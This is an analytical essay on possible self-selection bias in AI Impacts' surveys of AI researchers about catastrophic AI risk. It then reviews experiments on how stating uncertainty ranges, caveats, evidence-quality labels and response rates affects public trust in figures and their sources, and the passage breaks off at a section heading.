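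AI Impacts acknowledges that the logo trial was not a careful experiment. The trial also compared only how many people responded, not which people did. A logo that attracted worried researchers and repelled an equal number of sceptics would bias the result without changing the response rate.

The 2016 edition is better evidence against recognition as the cause, because AI Impacts was then almost unknown and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of only 2% from a survey that a different team sent to authors at the same two conferences in 2019. The lower figure could be a sign that the organisers' identity matters, but this survey also used a less demanding definition of advanced AI, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. It defined advanced AI as machines that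 outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while ESPAI's definition requires every task.

Self-selection could occur even if the invitation did not reveal that the survey asked about risk. People who like thinking about the future of AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and they may also be more worried or more hopeful than average.

#### Completion

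The 95% completion rate in 2023 is strong evidence against bias from people who started the survey but dropped out or skipped the extinction question. Even if all of them were unconcerned, the 47% on the general extinction variant would fall only to about 45%.

The 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing could see at most three pages, and AI Impacts says only the third mentions human extinction. Counting all 492 as unconcerned would lower the share on long-run outcomes from 38% to 32%. That is a larger drop than AI Impacts suggests by calling the possible bias "small", but it depends on the extreme assumption that none of them was worried.

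The low dropout rate is some evidence that the prospect of questions about extinction didn't keep many researchers from starting the survey. AI Impacts argues that if it had, more of those who did start would have quit when they reached those questions. But someone ten minutes into a questionnaire that pays $50 has a reason to finish that someone deleting an email doesn't have, and more than 15,000 of the people invited never opened the survey.

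#### Demographic comparisons

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the gap for industry, they found that women responded at 66% of the base rate, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%.

Senior researchers are consistently under-represented among respondents. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 edition, respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and 2,740 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,528 citations for a random sample of non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their respondents had lower h-indexes, a measure of a researcher's output and influence, and more often worked in academia. These findings give good support to Margaret Mitchell's guess that junior people are more willing to answer such e-mails.

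These gaps would bias the headline share only if the groups also differed in concern. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they were only about one in ten of those invited. Their lower response rate would reduce them to about one in fifteen respondents. If the share concerned were 20 percentage points lower among women than among men, the headline share would be too high by only 0.7 points. The Asian gap lowers the headline share instead, because respondents who did their undergraduate study in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe.

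Demographic checks can rule out some familiar problems with a survey, but they cannot detect selection on opinion among people with similar public profiles. For example, of two assistant professors with the same citation count, one may answer the survey because she finds the future of AI fascinating, while the other may ignore it because he thinks the topic is a waste of time.

#### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

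The most direct check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal", the option that described the subject as a particular interest. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts therefore concludes that people strongly motivated by existential risk are not responsible for the 5% median.

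This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not flood the survey. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of selection, because the people who had thought little about the subject also chose to respond. A researcher who has read nothing on the subject can still be mildly uneasy about AI, and that might be enough to prompt them to answer an e-mail about its future.

A writer who quotes the share of researchers answering 10% or more also can't defend it by pointing to a robust median, because the share can change while the median stays the same. A median of 5% requires only that at least half the answers are 5% or more and at least half are 5% or less. Among 100 researchers with that median, anywhere from none to 50 could answer 10% or more. Between 2022 and 2023, the share on long-run outcomes fell by ten points while the median didn't move.

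The median may also be less robust than it looks. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. If researchers at or above that level were 1.4 times as likely to respond as those below it, the true proportion would be just under half and the true median would be below 5%. Christiano's modest ratio of 1.5 would also put the median below 5%.

In Grace and colleagues' table, 34% of respondents who had thought little about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot. The 71% can't be right, because with 621 people in the first group and 1,113 in the second, it would leave only about 20 concerned respondents among the 970 or so who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. The same table gives 68% and 41% for extremely good outcomes, and the 71% and 41% have probably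 been swapped. If so, the shares for bad outcomes are 34% and 41%, which fit the overall 38% well. If interest in the subject were the only thing linking concern to responding, the true share would then be between 34% and 38%. The published 71% should not be quoted as evidence that thinking about AI makes researchers alarmed.

### Sceptics who stayed away and enthusiasts who didn't

Thomas Dietterich's refusal is direct evidence that some researchers declined because of their views, though Mitchell's is not. Dislike of the questions didn't keep every critic out. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, objecting in Scientific American to "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. His answers are in the data, but he may well decline another time. A survey repeated every year or two could lose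 sceptics this way even if its first edition was unbiased.

Anecdotes can't show how common such refusals are. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why, and two of the twelve who used it said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research. They mentioned advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention going to long-term risks instead of "systemic problems". AI Impacts suggests that something like 10% of non-respondents might not have taken part because of their opinions, but it doubts the number is that high and says the effect on the results would be small anyway.

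The arithmetic supports the last point. Suppose 10% of non-respondents declined on principle and none of them is concerned, while the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. A reported share of 40% should then have been about 37%. If two in twelve non-respondents declined on principle, the share should have been about 34%. However, twelve people are too few for a reliable estimate about tens of thousands. Even if they were a random sample, the true proportion could be anywhere from 2% to nearly half. They were not a random sample, since people with strong opinions about a survey are presumably the most likely to explain why they refused it. The replies may also understate the problem. AI Impacts points out that someone who says they lacked time might have found it if the subject had worried them more.

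There is equally good evidence of self-selection among people concerned about AI. AI Impacts says that people in the AI safety community often know of the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and that a few wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received their invitations. To bound their influence, suppose that everyone who had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts belonged to this community and gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Removing all of them would lower the 38% on long-run outcomes to 31%. This overcorrects, because a fair sample of the field would include some of these people.

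None of this measures *k* directly, but it suggests how large *k* could be. A ratio of 1.5 would lower the 38% by nine points, more than any one of these routes could do even on extreme assumptions. A ratio of 2 would lower it by about fifteen points, which would require several routes to operate near their limits together. A ratio of 3 would require some strong influence, not yet identified, among the people who never opened the survey. Christiano's 1.5 is therefore a reasonable allowance for bias, and 2 is a cautious one. Someone who thinks the ratio is higher should be able to explain why recipients' views affected their decision to respond so strongly when the e-mail told them so little.

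### Questioning the people who did not answer

The best way to learn what non-respondents think is to choose some of them at random and try much harder to get an answer. Müller and Bostrom tried this in their survey of 2012 and 2013. They had particular reason to worry about self-selection, because their letter to the 100 most-cited AI authors said the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. But the letter also urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile.

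Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents, 11 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and sent them personal e-mails pressing them to respond. Three of the 28 replied. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machine intelligence sooner than their group's median respondent, with a date for a 50% chance that was 25 years earlier. The third, from the conference, put that date 55 years later than the conference group's median but 9 years earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later arrival, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. Their exercise is even weaker evidence about alarm, because they compared only the dates and not the probabilities of catastrophe.

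With more success, the method could narrow the bounds a great deal. Suppose surveyors drew 300 of ESPAI's non-respondents at random, 210 of them (70%) answered, and 40% of those who answered were concerned. The share among all non-respondents would then be between 28%, if none of the remaining 90 were concerned, and 58%, if all of them were. The share among everyone invited would be between 30% and 55%, instead of between 6% and 91%. Sampling error would widen that range by several points at each end, but the result would no longer depend on guessing *k*.

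The main difficulty is getting 70% to answer. In the forum exchange, lilly proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying them more, perhaps $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. AI Impacts nevertheless lists paying some respondents much more than $50 as a way to estimate the remaining bias. This test would be useful even if the response rate rose but stayed below 70%. If higher pay brought in people with less interest in the subject and the share concerned fell, that would suggest that *k* is above 1.

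Some of the necessary data may already exist. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI. Of the 84 who answered, 49 gave usable responses that could be matched to their earlier ones. Since the 2016 survey asked about extremely bad outcomes, one could compare the 2016 answers of those 49 with those of the other respondents. A higher share of concerned answers among the 49 would suggest that concern makes researchers more likely to respond. This comparison would measure the effect of opinion on response directly, but a group of 49 could reveal only a large difference, and all of them had already been willing to answer such a survey once.

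## How readers react when a number comes with a range

In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If researchers this concerned were anywhere from two-thirds as likely to twice as likely to respond as others, the true share could be between 23% and 48%. A writer might fear that printing this range beside the figure would make readers distrust the number or the people behind it. Psychologists have tested this mainly with official statistics, such as unemployment counts and COVID-19 deaths. In most of their experiments, a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not lower trust in its source. A verbal caveat lowered trust in the number more, and sometimes lowered trust in the source too.

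### A range and a verbal caveat compared

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people in the UK. In the first, 1,122 people recruited online read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. For unemployment, the control group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work, according to an official report. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number and the writers of the report. Reactions hardly differed between topics, so the means below combine all three.

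| | No uncertainty | Range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by one point, an effect size of *d* = 0.75, where *d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader of the caveat would be at about the 23rd percentile of the control group. The caveat lowered trust in the source by less (*d* = 0.28). The range lowered trust in the number by 0.21 points (*d* = 0.17), which just missed statistical significance, and left trust in the source unchanged.

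The two texts differ in how much uncertainty they convey, as well as in whether they use words or numbers. The unemployment range extends only 5% either side of the estimate, so readers can see that the error is small. Readers of "somewhat higher or lower" had to imagine the error, and they evidently imagined a larger one. An exploratory analysis of a later experiment in the series fits this explanation, since perceived uncertainty statistically accounted for the whole effect on trust. A range may therefore protect trust partly by reassuring people. The caveat also contains the word "uncertainty", and the repetition of that word in the questionnaire may have inflated the ratings.

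### Readers barely notice how wide the range is

In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave 877 people the unemployment text with a range half as wide as the original, the original range, or one twice as wide. The matching verbal versions used "slightly", "somewhat" and "a lot" higher or lower.

Readers found the number about equally uncertain however large the stated uncertainty was. Averaged over both formats, trust in the source was 4.34 for the smallest uncertainty, 4.01 for the middle one and 4.23 for the largest. If readers had been weighing the size of the error, their trust in the source should have fallen at each step. Trust in the number was also higher for the smallest uncertainty than for the middle one, but trust at the largest uncertainty did not differ significantly from either.

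All three ranges came from the same data. The narrow one was a 68% confidence interval, the original a 95% interval and the wide one a 99.99% interval. (The main text of the paper swaps the labels of the narrow and wide ranges, but its methods section labels them correctly.) Participants were not shown the confidence levels. A writer can thus cut the width of a range by about half without changing the data, and readers can't tell if the confidence level isn't given.

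Even the doubled range reached only about 10% either side of the estimate, so this experiment alone can't show that readers ignore large errors. The third experiment used a much wider range, 17,000 to 215,000 around an estimated fall in unemployment of 116,000. That is 85% either side, yet it lowered trust in the number by only 0.10 points. This may reassure someone afraid to print a wide range. But if readers respond in much the same way to an error of 5% and one of 85%, they have learned little more from the range than that some error exists.

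### The same interval in different formats

The third experiment gave 1,200 people a short news story about that fall in unemployment. The control version gave only the figure, and seven others expressed the uncertainty in different ways.

| Format | How it expressed the uncertainty | Change in trust in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | "an estimated 116,000" | +0.13, not significant |
| Range with the estimate | 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000) | −0.10, not significant |
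| Implicit caveat | "there is a range around this figure" | −0.37, not significant |
| Range without the estimate | between 17,000 and 215,000 | about −0.5 |
| Plus or minus | 116,000 (±99,000) | about −0.5 |
| Explicit caveat | "there is some uncertainty around this figure" | about −0.5 |
| Word with plus or minus | "an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)" | about −0.5 |

Results varied within both the numerical and the verbal formats. The "±99,000" version lowered trust significantly, while the range with the central estimate, which contains exactly the same information, did not. Removing the central estimate from the range also seemed to lower trust. Chance could explain these differences, however, because the gap between the better and worse numerical formats was about 0.4 points and the margin of error on such a comparison was about 0.46. The word "estimated" didn't lower trust because readers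 didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. No format changed trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures compared with the control.

Van der Bles and colleagues preregistered their predictions for the fourth experiment. They recruited 1,050 people, matched to the UK population on age, gender and region, and chose a more divisive topic, net migration from the EU. Both the range and the "±" version made the figure of 101,000 seem more uncertain without significantly reducing trust in it. Only the explicit caveat reduced trust in the number (3.28 against 3.90, *d* = 0.42). Again, no format affected trust in the civil servants. People with favourable views of immigration trusted the figure and its source more than others did, but both groups reacted to the uncertainty in the same way.

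A non-significant result in one experiment may only mean that the experiment was too small. Van der Bles and colleagues therefore pooled their first four experiments, using only the two formats that all four had tested, the range with an estimate and the explicit caveat. The range lowered trust in the number by *d* = 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.24, so the loss is small but real. The caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source, while the caveat lowered that trust by 0.21.

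#### The test on the BBC News website

On 15 October 2019, visitors to a BBC News story saw one of three versions of its opening paragraph, in which unemployment had risen to 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They were then invited to answer a short questionnaire. Because of a fault, everyone saw the first version for most of an hour. The researchers discarded the affected answers, which left 1,531.

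In the BBC test, readers who saw the range thought the figure more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) but did not trust it, the statisticians or the journalist any less. This is the most realistic evidence that a range doesn't reduce trust, though the participants already tended to trust the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7. About three-quarters of the participants were men, and a similar proportion had a degree. They had also chosen to take part after seeing the figure, so the wording might have influenced who clicked, but the numbers of completed questionnaires for the three versions (549, 557 and 594) give no sign that it did. The only words tested were "an estimated", so the results don't show how readers react to an explicit verbal caveat.

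### Twelve countries, and forecasts as well as counts

Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One group also saw "range between 10% and 34%", and another read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale (0.11 standard deviations) and had no significant effect on trust in the source. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points (0.19 standard deviations) and trust in the source by 0.12 points (0.09 standard deviations).

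The result for the range is close to the earlier pooled estimate, although the top of this range was double the central figure. The verbal caveat's effect on trust in the number is only about a third of what van der Bles and colleagues found. Perhaps most people in the spring of 2020 already knew that figures about a new disease were uncertain. The control text also contained the word "about", but that probably made little difference, since such words had almost no effect in the earlier experiments. Nationality may partly explain the smaller effect, because the caveat increased perceived uncertainty more in the US and the UK than elsewhere.

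South Korea was the only country where the range clearly reduced trust in the number by more than the average across countries. Kerr and colleagues mention that South Koreans score high on an index of discomfort with uncertainty, but so do people in Japan and France, where nothing similar happened.

In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read either an estimate of current COVID-19 deaths (555 a day, range 439 to 698) or a projection for the coming week (591 a day, range 371 to 1,081). The verbal caveat again lowered trust in the number (3.76 versus 4.12, *d* = 0.25), but neither the range nor the caveat affected trust in the source. Readers who saw no range or caveat found the projection more uncertain than the current estimate but trusted it just as much. The projection's range was wider because Kerr and colleagues would not show people invented figures during a pandemic, so the study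 can't cleanly isolate the effect of forecasting.

In the second study, the range didn't lower trust in the number, but it didn't make the number seem more uncertain either. For current deaths, the uncertainty rating was 3.70 with the range and 3.72 without it. Participants may have skimmed past the brackets. Readers who ignore a range have no reason to trust the number less, but they also learn nothing from the range, so this study is weaker support for printing ranges than the first, in which readers did register the uncertainty.

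### Experiments that found something else

The main evidence against ranges comes from five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, reported by Kreps and Kriner (2020) in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. According to Kerr and colleagues, people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range rather than a single number expressed less trust in scientists generally. Kreps and Kriner concluded that a range "may be more intellectually honest" but erodes public confidence. They also found that playing down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies in the short term, though a later reversal in the projections might weaken that gain or even reduce trust. Criticism of the science by Democratic politicians undermined trust more than criticism by Republicans.

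Forecasting alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the British results, since Kerr and colleagues saw no such loss with projected deaths. A likelier reason is that the range replaced the single number instead of accompanying it. In the third British experiment, that format lowered trust in the number, though not in the source. The political setting may also have contributed. By 2020 American politicians were openly fighting over these projections, and readers could have taken a range as a sign that the critics were right. Kreps and Kriner also asked about scientists in general, but a broader question isn't necessarily more sensitive, since Van der Bles and colleagues found no effect when they asked about government statistics in general.

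A range raised trust in another American experiment. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) gave a representative national sample a prediction about sea level. Some participants read that global warming would raise the oceans by about four feet, according to Howe's description in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*. Others also read that the rise "could be as little as one foot or as much as seven feet". This second group trusted scientists more and thought sea-level rise was a more serious problem. Giving only the worst case produced no such gain, so the mention of seven feet alone can't explain the effect.

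Another group of the 1,174 participants read the best and worst cases, followed by a statement that global warming would make hurricanes more intense and that these would push seawater further inland, causing damage nobody could predict. This addition undid the benefit of the range. Howe attributes the loss to irreducible uncertainty, which scientists can't put limits on. But the storm text also introduced a new danger and made the message longer, so the experiment doesn't show that unquantified uncertainty alone was responsible.

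In a Stanford University release (2019), Howe suggested that scientists might emphasise uncertainty that has "predictable bounds" and avoid overwhelming people with the rest. That may be sensible when the remaining uncertainty is minor, but not when it is larger than the bounded part, as it could be with non-response.

Readers' prior expectations could explain why a range helped in one case and slightly hurt in the other. Howe points out that people who see a single temperature in a weather forecast already expect the real one to differ a little. To such readers, a sea-level forecast with no range may look overconfident, and adding a range makes the scientists more believable. An unemployment figure looks like a count, so readers who see a range learn that the figure is less exact than they assumed. Van der Bles and colleagues make this second point themselves and consider it reasonable for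 such readers to lower their trust. The explanation is incomplete, because readers of the projected deaths also expected more uncertainty, but a range didn't increase their trust.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected that stating uncertainty would make people trust evidence less if it supported their beliefs and more if it contradicted them. The title indicates that the effect did depend on this fit. Someone sure that experts fear AI might therefore resent a caveat that would reassure a sceptic. The migration experiment found no such split, but it divided people by whether they liked immigration, not by whether the figure of 101,000 matched what they already believed.

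### Reviews and meta-analyses

Gustafson and Rice sorted 48 experiments by the kind of uncertainty in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020). Quantified error, such as a range, had positive effects or none. Disagreement among experts never had a positive effect. The small loss of trust in numbers that van der Bles and colleagues found, and the larger concern that Kreps and Kriner raised, are exceptions to the pattern for quantified error. In an earlier experiment, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), Gustafson and Rice tested four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans, with texts on climate change, dangerous machinery and labels for genetically modified food. They mostly found no significant effect on credibility, belief or intended behaviour.

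The most direct check on the results on trust in the source is a meta-analysis by Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*. Across 28 studies, they found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on that trust, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect. Many of the experiments had flaws. In 18 of the 28, even the control text hinted at uncertainty with words such as "about" or "maybe", according to *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), an account of the meta-analysis in the trade magazine Reporterzy.info. Such a control could hide a real effect by shrinking the contrast, but Dries and colleagues still found no effect in the seven studies without major limitations of this kind.

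Dries and colleagues found no moderating effects when they compared subgroups, so their analysis does not support Reporterzy.info's further claim that numbers calm readers while vague words arouse suspicion. There is good evidence that readers trust a number more when it comes with a range than with a verbal caveat, but the evidence that they also trust the source more rests on small effects that appeared in only some experiments. The phrasing of a caveat may matter too. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which a warning that an estimate of British GDP was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" had no effect on trust in its source. Unlike "somewhat higher or lower", that warning gives a reason for the uncertainty.

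Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Mentioning technical uncertainty, which covers the limits of methods and measurements, left credibility unchanged but made attitudes towards the subject of the message slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.15). Admitting gaps in scientific knowledge raised credibility a little (*d* = 0.09) and didn't affect attitudes. The technical category includes both ranges and sentences such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower", so the pooled figure can't show which of the two changed attitudes more.

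### From unemployment figures to surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments opens by concluding that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". It correctly reports that a range slightly lowers trust in the number but not in the source, and that verbal caveats lower trust in both more than a range does. It wrongly gives the BBC sample as 1,700, the number who completed the questionnaire before exclusions.

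The summary's conclusion that people given numerical uncertainty "respond the way they should" is too generous. Readers should trust a number less as its range widens, but the second experiment found no steady decline in trust. AI Impacts also suggests that a verbal caveat may make people overestimate the uncertainty. That is plausible for an unemployment figure accurate to within 5%, but for a survey with a 15% response rate, "could be somewhat higher or lower" might just as easily make them underestimate it.

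A range for the share of concerned researchers would not look unusual beside those in the experiments. The range from 23% to 48% extends about 40% below the reported figure and 26% above it, which is narrower than the hospitalisation range that Kerr and colleagues used. But the typical message, "between 38% and 51% of AI researchers", gives a range without a central estimate, and that format lowered trust in the number in one of the British experiments. Readers could easily mistake any range for the share of researchers for a range for the probability of extinction, because the message includes a percentage for each.

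None of these experiments tested a statement that most of the people invited to a survey didn't answer. Such a statement contains a number but not a range, so the results for ranges don't automatically apply to it. A warning that worried researchers may have been keener to reply is closer to the verbal caveats, or even to the storm statement, because it suggests that the result is off in one direction without saying by how much. Unlike them, it names a cause, which might make it seem less suspicious or more damning. A careful writer might give a range and then add such a warning, but among these experiments only Howe's storm version combined a range with a caveat of this kind.

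The participants also judged a different kind of source, namely civil servants, statisticians and unnamed report writers with no obvious stake in the number. People may be less forgiving of a campaign that quotes someone else's survey to alarm them. The meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues can't show whether they are, because most of its studies used fictitious settings with no real communicator.

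Van der Bles and Kerr did not measure whether readers stay concerned, which a campaigner will also want to know. Their closest measure was how positive or negative the information made people feel, and van der Bles and colleagues found that uncertainty had no significant effect on it. Readers in Howe's study became more concerned when they saw a range, but that range described the size of the danger. A range around the share of worried researchers describes only how common an opinion is, so its upper end does not mean a worse catastrophe than its lower end.

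Results on behaviour give a campaigner more reason for caution. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports trials in Norway and the US of a message about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Adding the margin of error made people less willing to wear them in a surge of cases. Adding both the margin of error and a plain-language description of the uncertainty also lowered trust in the information in Norway, but the fall in the US was much smaller and not statistically significant. Evidently, American readers could still trust the information but be less inclined to act on it.

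## How readers react when told the evidence may be weak

Researchers in medicine have labelled evidence as strong or weak and measured how much the public trusts it, and survey researchers have asked people to judge surveys with higher or lower response rates. Both are closer to a response-rate caveat than a range is. People usually trusted weaker-looking evidence less, though how much less depended on who was reading and whether they liked the result.

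### Evidence labelled high or low quality

In June 2020 the medical journal The Lancet published an infographic on avoiding COVID-19 that rated the evidence for eye protection as low-certainty. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted it in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* to test how such a rating affects readers. Their version put the chance of infection or transmission at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it, and added a label.

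In the first experiment, 949 American adults read that the evidence was of either high or low quality. About half saw the word "certainty" instead of "quality", which made no difference to their ratings. Those who saw "low" rated the information's trustworthiness at 4.11 on a seven-point scale, against 4.74 for those who saw "high" (*d* = 0.39). The "low" group also thought eye protection was less effective and was slightly less inclined to wear it. People who were better with numbers reacted more strongly to the label.

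Everyone in that experiment saw a label, so the gap could have come from "low" reducing trust, "high" raising it, or both. A second experiment, with 1,191 Americans, added a version with no label.

| Mean rating (1 to 7) | Low quality | No label | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Likelihood of wearing it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

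Compared with no label, "low" reduced trust by *d* = 0.25 and perceived effectiveness by 0.19, while "high" made no significant difference to either. The drop in trust was mild. It equals the effect that Kerr and colleagues found in Britain for a vague verbal caveat about COVID-19 deaths, and is less than half the pooled effect of the caveats that van der Bles and colleagues tested. None of the differences in intended behaviour was significant. The first experiment did find an effect on behaviour, but it compared "low" with "high", whereas a communicator usually has to choose between "low" and no label. Between those two, the intention to wear eye protection differed by less than a tenth of a point.

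### What readers assume when nobody mentions quality

Readers who see no label seem to assume that the evidence is fairly good. Their trust was about two-thirds of the way from that of readers who saw a "low" rating to that of readers who saw a "high" one, and the remaining gap of 0.2 points may be due to chance. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people who saw no label responded as if the evidence were of high quality, which is a slightly stronger claim than their figures support.

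Another explanation is that readers start with no view about quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to print a caveat. If readers assume the evidence is good, a writer who leaves the caveat out is relying on a false belief. If they assume nothing, the word "low" may affect them more than it should. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because both predict a large drop for "low" and little or no gain for "high".

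A 15% response rate leaves open whether a survey's result is bad. Readers may react differently when told that the quality of evidence is uncertain than when told it is low. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK, reported in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. All participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die, which was 8 in 100 in the first experiment.

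Some participants in that first experiment also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking. Both statements lowered trust in the figure and made people less willing to base decisions on it. In the second experiment, participants who read that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low" also trusted the figure less than those who read nothing about quality. The third experiment compared this ambiguous statement with a plain "low" and found no significant difference, so on average readers treated evidence of unknown quality much as they treated evidence known to be poor.

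This reaction is defensible, though it looks like a mistake. People seldom raise doubts about their own evidence without cause, so a reader may take any such doubt as a sign that something is wrong. Schneider and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Readers may draw the same inference from a sentence such as "worried researchers may have been more likely to respond", even if the writer has no evidence that this happened.

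In the third experiment, giving a reason for the low rating made no significant difference. Compared with giving no rating, the label "low" alone significantly lowered trust, but "low, because there is disagreement between experts" and "low, because there is a lack of data" did not. Reasons might therefore soften the reaction a little, but the experiment was too small to establish this. It also used a mortality statistic that few participants would have wanted to investigate further.

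All five experiments measured trust in the information rather than in its source, and the three British ones named no source. They show that admitting a weakness makes a number somewhat less credible, but they didn't test whether it also damages the reputation of the campaign citing the number.

### Response rate, sample size and sponsor

The most direct evidence on response rates comes from Germany. In *The Role of Heuristics in processing Survey Results*, Stadtmüller, Silber and colleagues (2022) asked 2,427 members of a panel drawn at random from the population to read four short descriptions of a survey on European integration and say how much they trusted each result. The descriptions varied in response rate, number of participants, result, and whether they called the survey representative.

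The effect of these details depended on what Stadtmüller and colleagues call sophistication, the average of a person's education and interest in European integration. The table gives the estimated change in trust for people at the two ends of that scale, relative to the lowest response rate or the smallest sample in the experiment.

| Detail in the description | Least sophisticated readers | Most sophisticated readers |
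|---|---|---|
| Response rate of 30% | +0.14 | +0.41 |
| Response rate of 50% | +0.15 | +0.83 |
| 1,000 participants | −0.06 | +0.63 |
| 5,000 participants | +0.09 | +1.14 |
| "Representative" | −0.12 | +0.19 |

The least sophisticated readers seem to have hardly used the response rate, and none of the changes for them was statistically significant. The most sophisticated readers gave a survey with a 50% rate much more credit than one with the lowest rate. For readers halfway along the sophistication scale, the estimated gain was about half a point. A writer who discloses a 15% rate should expect the largest reaction from well-educated readers interested in the subject, who may also make up much of the audience for an article on AI policy.

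*What Influences Trust in Survey Results?* (Stadtmüller, Silber and Beuthner, 2022), the better-known study by members of the same group, showed 3,313 people descriptions of a survey about tax relief for commuters but didn't vary the response rate. Information about the survey's quality affected trust only slightly compared with readers' own characteristics. The number of participants and the word "representative" did affect trust, especially among people with greater cognitive ability, for which the study used education as a proxy.

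Stefkovics and Kmetty (2025), in *Trust in Survey Results. A Cross-country Replication Experiment*, repeated that study in the United States and Hungary and added a more divisive topic, the economic effects of immigration. Sample size again had the largest effect on trust. For the commuting survey, having 10,000 participants instead of 100 raised trust by 1.17 points out of seven among Americans and by 0.40 among Hungarians. Describing the survey as representative had a significant effect in only one of the four tests, and that effect was small.

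Readers trust large samples more than they should. Increasing the number of participants from 1,000 to 10,000 raised Americans' trust by almost half a point, though a larger sample does not reduce self-selection. A message that mentions ESPAI's 2,778 respondents alongside its 15% response rate may therefore regain some of the trust it loses by disclosing the rate.

Changing the sponsor made little difference on average, moving trust by 0.07 to 0.27 points in the two countries. But reactions to the immigration survey split along political lines. When Fox News presented it, left-leaning Americans gave it a trust score below 2, while right-leaning Americans gave it nearly 3.5. Presser and others had earlier found that naming a sponsor with a stake in the issue made a poll less credible on four of six issues, according to Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Experimental Vignettes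 in Telephone Surveys to Study how Survey Methods*. For ESPAI, the equivalent would be naming funders linked to effective altruism. Most readers might not react, but those who already distrust the movement could react strongly.

#### Adding a methods note

Experiments that vary the response rate show how readers compare one rate with another, but there is less evidence on whether to print the rate at all, and it is less consistent. Holbrook and colleagues report that Johnson, Silber and Darling (2024), in *Public perceptions of pollsters in the United States*, gave a national sample of Americans several details of a survey's methods and found that this significantly lowered trust in the findings. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the details had alerted people to the survey's limitations. Kuru, Pasek and Traugott (2017), in *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion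 Polls*, compared poll reports that gave no details of method with reports that gave extensive details, and the results were mixed, according to Stefkovics and Kmetty. Neither experiment isolated the effect of the response rate. A methods note can also contain reassuring facts, such as random sampling, which could offset the effect of a low rate.

Johnson and colleagues also found that Americans rated "pollsters" as less honest and ethical than "survey researchers", but these negative views didn't lower their trust in the results.

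### Judging the method or dismissing the result

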